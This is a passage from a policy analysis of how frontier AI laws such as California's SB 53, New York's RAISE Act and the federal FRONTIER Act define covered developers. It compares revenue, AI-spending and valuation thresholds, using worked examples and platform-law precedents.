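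"Gross revenues" means revenue before subtracting costs, but a developer that sells through a cloud company could argue that the cloud company's share was never the developer's revenue. Suppose a lab's customers pay $600 million in a year, all through cloud companies that keep a quarter. The lab's revenue is $600 million on a gross basis and $450 million on a net basis, so the accounting treatment decides whether it is a large frontier developer.

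OpenAI's figures show how big the difference can be. The company had indicated annualised revenue of $70 billion for September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). In October it told investors the figure was almost $50 billion, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (published by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*).

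According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the earlier, higher figure counted OpenAI's sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does with its own. The $20 billion reduction therefore did not reflect lost business. If the counting method explains the whole difference, customers were paying at an annual rate of about $70 billion, and partners were keeping about $20 billion of it.

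The correction would not have changed OpenAI's status under any of the revenue thresholds discussed here. At a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, or $500 million in less than four days. New York's test for 2027 will be based on revenue for the whole of 2026, not on either September figure. But even on the lower count, OpenAI brought in about $4.2 billion in September alone, more than eight times the $500 million threshold.

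The accounting method would matter a lot if a rule used revenue to divide costs among companies. New York's large frontier developers must pay pro rata shares of the regulator's costs, but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the regulator chose revenue, and two developers each had $70 billion in sales to customers, of which partners kept $20 billion. If one developer included the partners' share and reported $70 billion, while the other excluded it and reported $50 billion, the first would pay 58% of the costs and the second 42%, although their businesses were the same size. A market share test would have the same problem.

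Sales between affiliates can also move a company across the threshold. For example, a cloud company might control an AI lab and rent it $300 million worth of computing a year. Outside customers pay the cloud company another $100 million and the lab $250 million. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $650 million, while consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within the group, give $350 million. The word "collectively" in the three laws could support either total, though the consolidated one is a better measure of the group's size.

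A legislature could settle most of these questions in one sentence by referring to revenue in audited, consolidated accounts. New York may not need a new statute, because its regulator can make rules to implement the act, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

### Unrelated sales, and labs with no sales

Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) criticized SB 53's revenue test in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025. They quoted the California Report's warning that company-wide figures miss small developers and catch companies in other industries. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

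SB 53's compute test addresses much of the concern about companies in other industries. Despite its $200 billion in annual sales, the conglomerate that sells groceries, engines and insurance isn't a frontier developer unless it trains a very large model itself. At the rental price and chip performance assumed earlier for Anthropic's draft bill, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, or 0.07% of the conglomerate's annual sales.

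A conglomerate that trained a frontier model as an experiment would have the full duties of a large frontier developer without having sold any AI. This makes sense for safety rules, because the conglomerate would have trained the kind of model that worries legislators and could easily afford to write a safety framework. Its total revenue reflects its ability to pay, but would be a bad basis for a levy meant to fall on the AI industry.

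The trade groups put more weight on the small developers that the test leaves out, and gave DeepSeek as their example. DeepSeek was a poor example for an argument about revenue, because SB 53's compute threshold was nearly thirty times R1's training compute, so R1 would not have brought the company under the law even without a revenue test. The letter also described the bill as covering only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but the September text already gave smaller frontier developers some duties.

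Anthropic wrote in support of the bill, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Only the second argument can justify SB 53's revenue test, because the compute test already excludes companies that don't train very large models. The two letters therefore disagree on the fairly narrow question of whether a company that has trained a frontier model should be spared the heavier duties because its revenue is low.

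There is a reasonable case for sparing a startup with little money from the extra duties, but much less of one for sparing a lab with rich investors. The revenue test treats both the same way. Money from selling shares is not revenue, because investors are buying part of the company rather than its products. The $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised would pay for about fifty training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the same assumed price. If the lab completed one before it had any sales, it would be a frontier developer with only the basic duties.

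Among other duties, such a lab would escape SB 53's requirement that large frontier developers send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. That duty is particularly relevant because a lab with nothing on sale may use its best models only internally, for instance to speed up its own research. Its basic transparency report isn't due until it releases a model to others. The state would still hear about a critical safety incident, but it might learn very little before one happened.

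Lowering the revenue threshold would not fix this, because a lab with no revenue falls below any positive number.

### Senator Sanders's test

Counting only AI revenue excludes a conglomerate's sales from unrelated businesses, such as groceries. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does this with its test of $500 million in AI revenue. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, also from June 2026, is more specific about which revenue counts, with a threshold of $200 million in receipts from data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and robotics.

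Those four categories reach well beyond companies that develop models. Suppose customers pay an AI lab $250 million, the lab spends $220 million of that renting chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company pays $205 million to the owner of the data centre. All three companies pass $200 million in revenue from the same original sales. Lawmakers writing a safety rule have little reason to treat the owner of a building like the developer of a model. They have a better reason to do so when designing a fund to give the public a share of the AI boom, since a good part of the money may end up with the owners of chips and buildings.

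Receipts also don't measure profit. A broker that rents computing for $195 million and rents it out for $201 million passes the threshold, although it has only $6 million left for staff and other costs. If companies above the threshold owed a large cash payment, it could ruin the broker, while a software company with $190 million in receipts and high profits paid nothing. A levy paid in shares would avoid the cash problem but still would not depend on each company's profit.

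The definition of "AI services" includes a compute threshold, which the government could raise as computing becomes cheaper or otherwise adjust. The threshold should keep ordinary software with a small model inside it from counting as an AI service, but it requires a company to know which model each payment was for. OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in August 2025, sent some ChatGPT questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model, and one monthly subscription covered both. If a company's large model is above the threshold and its small one is below it, somebody must decide how much of each subscription counts. Splitting the subscription by the computing each model used would attribute much more of it to the large model than splitting it by the number of questions.

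The bill would also require buyers to report to the tax authority when their purchases exceed $25 million. Tax authorities rely heavily on this kind of check, because a seller is less likely to understate its income if the buyer has reported the payment. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that for 2014 to 2016, individuals misreported about 55% of income that nobody else reported and about 6% of income subject to substantial reporting by others. Companies keep better records than individuals, so the effect on them would probably be smaller.

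Buyer reports would work best for labs with a few very large customers, but they would miss most consumer sales. An app with a million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $240 million a year, yet no subscriber pays close to $25 million. A company that sells only to businesses could also pass $200 million without appearing in any report if it had nine customers paying $23 million each. A buyer that spends $60 million on cloud services may have to rely on the seller's invoice to know how much of that was for AI.

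The bill's strongest measure for dealing with mixed businesses is to force companies to separate AI from their other operations. A separate AI company has its own accounts, which show its revenue. This would help a regulator once a company was covered, but to determine whether a mixed company is covered, someone must first estimate whether its AI receipts exceed $200 million.

Separation also replaces one estimate with another. Suppose a search company moves its models into a new AI company under the same owner and must then pay to keep using them to answer searches. A price of $150 million a year would leave the AI company below the threshold on those sales, while $300 million would put it above. Tax law's standard test is what unrelated companies would have charged each other. The prices that developers publish for access to their models offer some guidance, although a customer as large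 as a search engine would expect a steep discount.

Forcing a company to separate its AI business is also a severe way to find out how much AI revenue it has, since a legislature could require separate accounts instead. A company that has built one system for search, advertising and AI would have to divide its staff, data and computers. A legislature might want that for other reasons, such as limiting market power.

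### AI revenue inside search, advertising and cloud services

A company that keeps separate accounts for AI still needs a rule for products that combine AI with something else. Different rules can give very different results, as Google's office software shows. Until January 2025, one of its business plans cost $12 per user a month, and access to the Gemini AI models cost another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14.

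The AI revenue in the $14 price can be counted in three ways. The first counts only the $2 by which the price rose when Google added Gemini. The second divides the price in proportion to what each part would cost on its own, as accountants often do with bundles. Gemini made up $20 of the earlier $32 total, so its share of the $14 is $8.75. The third counts the full $14 because the product includes AI. For a company with 10 million such users, the three methods give yearly AI revenue of $240 million, $1.05 billion and $1.68 billion. The lowest figure is above Sanders's threshold but below a threshold of $500 million.

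AI revenue is harder to measure in search because users pay nothing. A search engine may show an AI-written answer above the usual links and earn its money from advertisements on the page. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year from pages with such answers. The company could count all $20 billion as AI revenue, or it could run an experiment that hides the answers from some users and count only the revenue the answers add. If the answers raised revenue from $19.6 billion to $20 billion, AI revenue would be $400 million. If they reduced revenue because people clicked on fewer advertisements, AI revenue would be negative.

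The experiment better measures what AI adds to sales, but it is a bad basis for a threshold. Only the company can run it, and the result depends on what the company chooses to compare. It also misses the benefit of defensive spending. For example, a search company may add AI answers to stop users from leaving for a competitor's chatbot, but a short experiment won't show how many users it would otherwise have lost over several years.

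In advertising, the amount of revenue that counts as AI revenue depends mostly on how the law defines AI. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, and it uses machine learning to choose which advertisements people see. SB 53, the RAISE Act and most other laws define an AI model broadly, as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Under that definition, nearly all of Meta's advertising revenue depends on AI. Most of it would not count if the law included only revenue from general-purpose models, and almost none would have counted in 2024 if the law included only revenue from AI products sold separately.

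Cloud companies can identify the customers who rent AI chips. But the same chips can simulate the weather or search for new drugs, and the cloud company may not know what a customer is running. Counting all revenue from these chips is easy to check but somewhat too broad. Counting only AI work would require the cloud company to look into its customers' operations, which many customers would resist.

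Companies that sell both AI and other products can produce a figure for their AI business when they want to. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed an annual run rate of $13 billion. But Microsoft chose what to include in that figure. It had a reason to count generously when investors wanted to see growth from AI, and it would have a reason to count narrowly if a levy depended on the number.

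The United Kingdom's digital services tax, introduced in 2020, applies to groups with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, if more than £25 million of it comes from UK users. When revenue comes only partly from these activities, the company must divide it on a "just and reasonable" basis, and the tax authority can challenge the result. An AI law could use the same approach, but it would need to define the activity it covers more narrowly than "AI", because it is much easier to identify a search engine than to work out how much a model contributes to one.

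To apply a revenue threshold, a regulator only needs to know whether a company's AI revenue exceeds it, whereas a tax requires an exact figure. The regulator could start with revenue from AI products that the company sells separately, such as chatbot subscriptions and paid access to its models. If that exceeds $500 million, the regulator doesn't need to decide what share of search or advertising revenue to add. That decision would hardly matter for OpenAI, and Google would probably exceed the threshold on separate sales alone.

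A narrow count of AI revenue could leave out a company that trains frontier models but gives them away and makes its money from something else, such as advertising. The company could fall below the threshold even if hundreds of millions of people use its models. California's test avoids this problem because it counts the advertising revenue too.

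## Should the test be how much a company spends on AI development?

A spending test measures what a company spends on AI rather than what it earns, so it can cover a well-funded lab with no products on sale. Early versions counted only the cost of training models. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a model only if it met a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for their frontier models. Later proposals count everything a company spends on developing AI.

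### The cost of one training run

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, which is a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> at 40% utilisation. It performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price halves to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million, while the FLOP count stays the same. At any price below $1.44 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

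California's legislators wanted that effect. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the most common criticism of the bill's compute threshold was that it would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, and the cost test was meant to address this. A fixed dollar amount is in effect a compute threshold that rises as computing prices fall. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at $2 an hour and 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 50 cents.

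A spending test has a drawback in a law aimed at dangerous models, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls as computing gets cheaper and as better methods need less of it. If the price of computing and the amount needed both halve, an equally dangerous model costs a quarter as much to train.

SB 1047 valued computing at the average market price of renting it from a cloud company when training began, so a developer that owned its chips couldn't avoid the law by reporting only its electricity bill. But the cost of a training run, even when measured well, is a small part of what a developer spends. At $2 an hour per chip, the main training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.3 million, not counting salaries, data and the experiments that led to the design. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments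 and unreleased models rather than on the final training of models it released.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the test on a company's annual budget instead of a single training run. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of making them capable across many kinds of intellectual task. A company that spends $2 billion a year on software to recognise tumours in scans would be exempt.

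The wording is an illustration. A legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

Part of their argument is that total spending avoids many disputes about how to count. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, a compute rule must specify whether the lost work counts. If a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, the rule must specify whether the new model is also covered. States might answer these questions differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's did not. A spending test counts the failed run because the company paid for it, and it covers the company whether or not the new model would have crossed a compute threshold.

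A spending threshold also covers developers whose small models are unusually good. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger ones at programming and mathematics. OpenAI could also run hundreds of such models together on one task, and the combined system might be more dangerous than a single large model. If the threshold is the company's budget, nobody has to decide which of these models or combinations is large enough.

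Some lawmakers would rather base the threshold on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. A spending test doesn't create that incentive, although it can discourage safety work to a lesser extent if the cost of that work counts towards the total.

They also expect a spending threshold to need less frequent revision, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. They estimate that five to ten American companies were at the frontier in 2025. Although the list may well be stable, the companies' budgets are changing. By July 2026, a bill in Congress had a top tier that began at more than three times their annual figure.

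Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company could split its research among several legal entities so that none of them spends $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion would be easy to spot. This is persuasive for a parent and its subsidiaries, but less so for a lab that contracts out its work to companies it doesn't own, unless the law counts what the lab pays them.

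The second, more serious difficulty is that if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies spending far less than $1 billion could build models that help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily on society's defences, and argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because their models would pose further risks. A spending test is therefore best used to find the companies most likely to meet new dangers first, and can't establish that companies below the threshold are safe.

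### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) came out on 7 July 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, and used the same figure. It suggested exempting smaller developers, with a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. Anthropic said these were examples it had discussed internally, and asked startups for their views.

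Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a more definite test, combining a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with either $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

The revenue threshold rose fivefold, and only AI revenue now counts. The spending threshold stayed the same, but it no longer counts capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Suppose a company spends $5 billion in a year building data centres to rent to others, and $200 million training its own model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would have met the 2025 spending test because of the data centres, but it doesn't meet the 2026 one. That is the right result if the aim is to find large developers rather than companies that rent out data centres.

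However, removing capital spending creates a problem for a lab that buys its own chips. Suppose a lab pays $2 billion for chips that will last five years and spends another $500 million a year on research. Its accounts would normally spread the cost of the chips over five years, at about $400 million a year. Spreading the cost would keep the lab under the threshold every year, but counting the whole purchase at once would put it over in the first year. The framework doesn't specify which method applies.

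None of these figures would have exempted Anthropic. When it announced a new investment round, Anthropic reported that its revenue run rate had passed $5 billion by August 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it took in more than $11.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The higher revenue threshold mattered to smaller competitors, because a lab with $300 million in AI revenue and $400 million in research spending would have been covered under the 2025 figures but exempt under the 2026 ones.

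### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed spending test so far is in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

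The U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts paid or incurred attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It counts them whether a company expenses them at once or capitalises them, which means recording them as an asset and spreading the cost over several years. A lab that buys $2 billion of chips for training therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading the cost.

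The bill has three tiers, and each company owes the duties of its own tier and every tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million *and* development spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly independent audit; regular reports on risks from internal use; yearly registration with a fee |
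| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion *and* development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a verification organisation that the government has licensed, with a report at least every six months |

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it, but should fail the verification organisation's assessment.

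The bill counts a developer's revenue and spending, together with its affiliates', over the previous 36 months, and sets the company's tier on the first day of each month. The Commerce Department would not calculate these totals itself. A threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure in Anthropic's framework. The lab that spends $400 million a year on research, which Anthropic's framework exempts, would be a large frontier developer after three years at that level if it had also trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The top tier's $10 billion threshold averages about $3.3 billion a year.

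The long period also smooths out uneven budgets. A company that spends $1.1 billion in one year and very little afterwards would fall below a calendar-year threshold the next year, though it might still be running the model it had trained. The FRONTIER Act would count that spending for three years. Chips may last longer than that, so a lab that made one large purchase could leave the tier while still training on the same machines.

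The federal bill's monthly calculation brings companies into its large tier sooner. The lab in the earlier example, which sells $10 million of AI services in January 2026 and grows by 20% a month, becomes a large frontier developer under the three state laws on 1 January 2028. Its total revenue passes $50 million in April 2026. If it had already trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion, it would join the federal bill's large tier on 1 May 2026 and then have 90 days to publish a framework. This assumes the law was already in force, since the bill allows everyone at least a year after enactment.

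### From a revenue test to a spending test

Seven weeks before introducing the bill, Obernolte and Trahan released a longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which measured size by revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. A lab with no revenue could have trained a model of any size without having any duties under the draft.

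*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary written for the Canary Institute, named this gap the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence. The commentary credits the FRONTIER Act with closing it, because the Act's bottom tier no longer has a revenue test and its upper tiers count spending.

The bill closes only part of the gap. Any lab that begins training a large enough model must now report serious incidents, whatever its income. But the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor, register, or report on risks from internal use. Its public report on a model isn't due until it makes the model available to others. Safe Superintelligence could spend most of its investors' money without having to disclose much,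 unless it had a serious incident.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects to how it defines the top tier. He points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, and would escape the assessment of its safety practices. He wants Congress to cover any company that passes either the spending test or the revenue test.

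That change would cover the wealthy lab, but also the conglomerate that sells $200 billion of groceries, engines and insurance a year. If the conglomerate trained a single frontier model for $139 million, its grocery sales alone would make it a *very large* frontier developer. The bill as written would put it in the bottom tier, because it spends far less than $1 billion on AI.

Removing the revenue test would work better than making it an alternative, because spending alone covers the research lab and leaves the conglomerate in the bottom tier. The revenue test also adds little. Its threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so it exempts almost no companies from the large tier except labs that sell next to nothing, and those are the companies a spending test is best at finding. The revenue test can't be justified as a way to spare small firms, since a company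 that has spent $1 billion on development can afford an auditor.

The change from the June draft also reduced some companies' duties. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model and spent $700 million on development over three years would be a large developer under the June draft but in the bottom tier under the July bill. The June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed verification organisation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill keeps that duty only for the top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies.

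Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Several safety advocates who had disliked the draft viewed the bill more favorably. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

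Most of the public argument, however, was about other provisions. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for verification would take years to develop. It doesn't discuss the size thresholds. The praise is therefore weak evidence that the spending test is well designed. The main criticism of the thresholds, apart from King's, is that the Commerce Department could raise them but not lower them.

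### Which spending counts?

A company's total spending is easy to add up, but its spending on AI development depends on how it divides shared costs. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" development but gives no method for dividing those costs.

A developer often trains new models and serves customers on the same chips. Suppose it pays $3 billion for chips that spend 30% of their time on training, 60% on answering customers and 10% idle. If the developer divides the cost over all hours, training accounts for $900 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold. If it leaves out idle hours, training accounts for a third of the cost, or $1 billion, which meets the threshold. The developer also pays for the chips before anyone knows how it will use them, so a total that was correct at first might need revising a year later.

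**Cloud credits.** Cloud companies sometimes invest in AI labs by giving them computing instead of cash. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took this form. A lab that gives shares in exchange for $600 million worth of credits has in effect paid for them, so the amount should count. If it receives the credits free as a promotion, it has arguably paid nothing, although it can train the same model. Discounts have a similar effect, because a lab that pays 60% of the list price can do $1 billion worth of training for $600 million. Congress could solve both problems by borrowing SB 1047's rule of pricing all computing at market rates.

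Labs pay many researchers partly in shares, so measuring development spending requires valuing those shares. A private company's shares have no daily market price, so its development spending could rise just because investors had become more optimistic about it.

**Running models.** The bill doesn't list the cost of running finished models for customers. Leaving it out makes sense because that cost rises with a model's popularity, and a company could spend billions answering questions without developing anything new. But developers also run models during development, both in reinforcement learning and when they use existing models to write code for the next. If the test depends on what the money was for, those costs should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, a model that keeps learning while customers use it. The same computation would then both serve customers and train the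 model, and a spending test would have to divide it between the two, as a compute test would.

**Other kinds of AI.** Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose models, while the FRONTIER Act counts spending on all AI. A carmaker that had spent $1.5 billion on self-driving software over three years and then trained one frontier model as an experiment would be a large frontier developer under the bill. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, it would be far below the threshold. The bill's version is easier to apply because nobody has to separate general-purpose projects from other AI projects, but the total is then a weaker sign of how much frontier work a company does.

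**Safety work.** The bill explicitly counts spending on security and evaluation, which lawmakers presumably want to encourage. If a developer with revenue above $50 million had spent $980 million on training, spending another $20 million to test its models for dangerous abilities would make it a large frontier developer, so it could avoid an audit by testing less.

Excluding safety work from the total would remove the incentive to cut it, but would give companies a reason to label ordinary development as safety work. Much development could plausibly count as either. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. A narrower exclusion for payments to outside evaluators would be easier to police, since each payment has an invoice and an independent recipient. In practice, the incentive to cut safety work affects only companies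 just below a threshold. A company that spends $3 billion on training will be in the large tier however little it spends on testing.

### Checking the figures

Revenue has an advantage over AI development spending because accountants have long audited it, whereas AI development spending is not a standard line in company accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $49 billion in research and development costs for 2024, but that figure covers everything from phones to driverless cars. It also includes only a share of the depreciation on the chips Alphabet bought that year, not their purchase price. Any reasonable estimate of Alphabet's AI development spending is far above $10 billion over three years, so the uncertainty doesn't matter in its case, but it does for a mid-sized private lab that publishes no accounts.

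The FRONTIER Act gives the government little information in such a case. A large developer must register its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to report its revenue or spending. A developer that decides it is below the threshold doesn't register, and the bill doesn't require it to show how it decided this. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring every frontier developer to file its total yearly spending on AI development, with a breakdown and an auditor's signature. American tax law already requires companies to separate domestic from foreign research costs, so they have records to start from.

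The rule for adding up connected companies also needs fixing. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is linked to it through one in either of two other ways. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a lab directly, which is the most common arrangement. California's law covers both direct and indirect control. A court might well read the federal bill as covering both too, but a company close to the threshold could argue for leaving out its parent's spending.

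A spending test is even harder to apply to foreign developers. The bill counts amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law usually means trade among the states or between the United States and other countries. A Chinese lab that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres could argue that little of its spending qualifies, even if Americans use its models. Lower wages would also let it do more research for the same money.

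Outside estimates for such companies vary widely with what they include. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 cost about $5.3 million at rental prices, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers a single run and the second covers equipment bought over several years for every purpose. But the first would put DeepSeek far below a $1 billion threshold, while the second could put it above, depending on when it bought the servers and how much it used them for development.

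A regulator can still roughly check a company's spending by looking at its hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for about 19,000 chips running continuously for three years. A data centre with that many chips is hard to hide, because it needs a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, and chip sellers and cloud companies have records of their customers. The regulator can use this check to identify companies that ought to explain why they haven't registered, but not to tell whether the chips were training models or serving users.

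## Can valuation identify the largest AI companies?

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price comes from the stock market for a listed company and from the latest funding round for a private one. A valuation test doesn't require dividing shared costs or bundled sales, because investors price the company as a whole. For the same reason, it can't separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

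### Counting the shares

Even a listed company can have two valuations on the same day. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. These valuations imply share counts of about 18 billion and 13.4 billion, respectively.

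The larger number is probably the fully diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) describes the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic briefly reached that morning as fully diluted, and it also implies about 18 billion shares. A threshold of $1.5 trillion would cover Anthropic under the larger count but not the smaller one, so a law must specify which shares to include.

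Valuation is less reliable for private companies because the usual calculation multiplies the latest share price by the total number of shares, as though every share were the same. New investors often receive extra rights, most commonly a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back before other shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company.

Suppose a lab has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million new shares, with a liquidation preference, at $100 each. It raises $1 billion, and its headline valuation is $10 billion (100 million shares at $100). Suppose also that a buyer will acquire the lab next year for either $12 billion or $800 million, with equal odds.

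| | Sale at $12 billion | Sale at $800 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new share | $120 | $80 | $100 |
| One ordinary share | $120 | $0 | $60 |
| The whole lab | $12 billion | $0.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

The new shares are worth what investors paid for them. An ordinary share is worth only $60, because the new investors take everything if the lab does badly. The headline valuation is therefore more than 50% too high.

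Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found errors of about this size in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the terms in legal filings to value 135 American private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. The headline figures were 48% too high on average, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

### Precedents from platform law

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have all written valuation into rules for large online platforms, though only the European rule is in force.

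| Rule | Valuation threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act (2022) | €75 billion | Average over the last financial year |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (2023 version, never passed) | $550 billion | Average over any 180 days in the past two years |
| China's draft platform guidelines (2021) | 1 trillion yuan, about $156 billion at the time | End of the previous year |

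The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. It presumes that a company has enough economic weight to be a gatekeeper if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Either way, the company must provide the same platform service in at least three member countries. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

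A company that meets all these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. It may argue that, exceptionally, the circumstances of its service mean it isn't a gatekeeper, but the Commission can reject a weak argument without a full investigation. The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it misses some of the thresholds, and market value is one of the factors it may weigh.

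The Commission designated ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023 because it met the valuation test, even though its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. ByteDance objected that its high valuation came mainly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the objection in July 2024, reasoning that the valuation, together with TikTok's large number of European users, reflected ByteDance's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users.

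The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2023) would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. It covered a platform that other businesses depended on, with at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States. The platform also needed a billion users worldwide, or an owner with either US sales or an average market value above $550 billion. Amazon's US sales were about $400 billion in 2023, and the other likely targets sold less, so in practice coverage depended on valuation or worldwide users.

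Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version of the bill in June 2026 that drops the valuation test. It covers platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual gross revenue and a reach of at least 34% of US households or users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's fact sheet, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*. The Reason Foundation's *AICOA would replace successful American competition policy with rigid rules*, which opposes the bill, predicts that it will apply mainly to Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple.

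The change matters a lot for an AI company. In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) put Anthropic's value on 24 November at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. That valuation is far above the old valuation threshold, but it implies sales of about $37 billion, only around a fifth of the new revenue threshold. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could have met the valuation test in May 2027, after 180 days of trading, though it would still have needed to run a platform that other businesses depended on.

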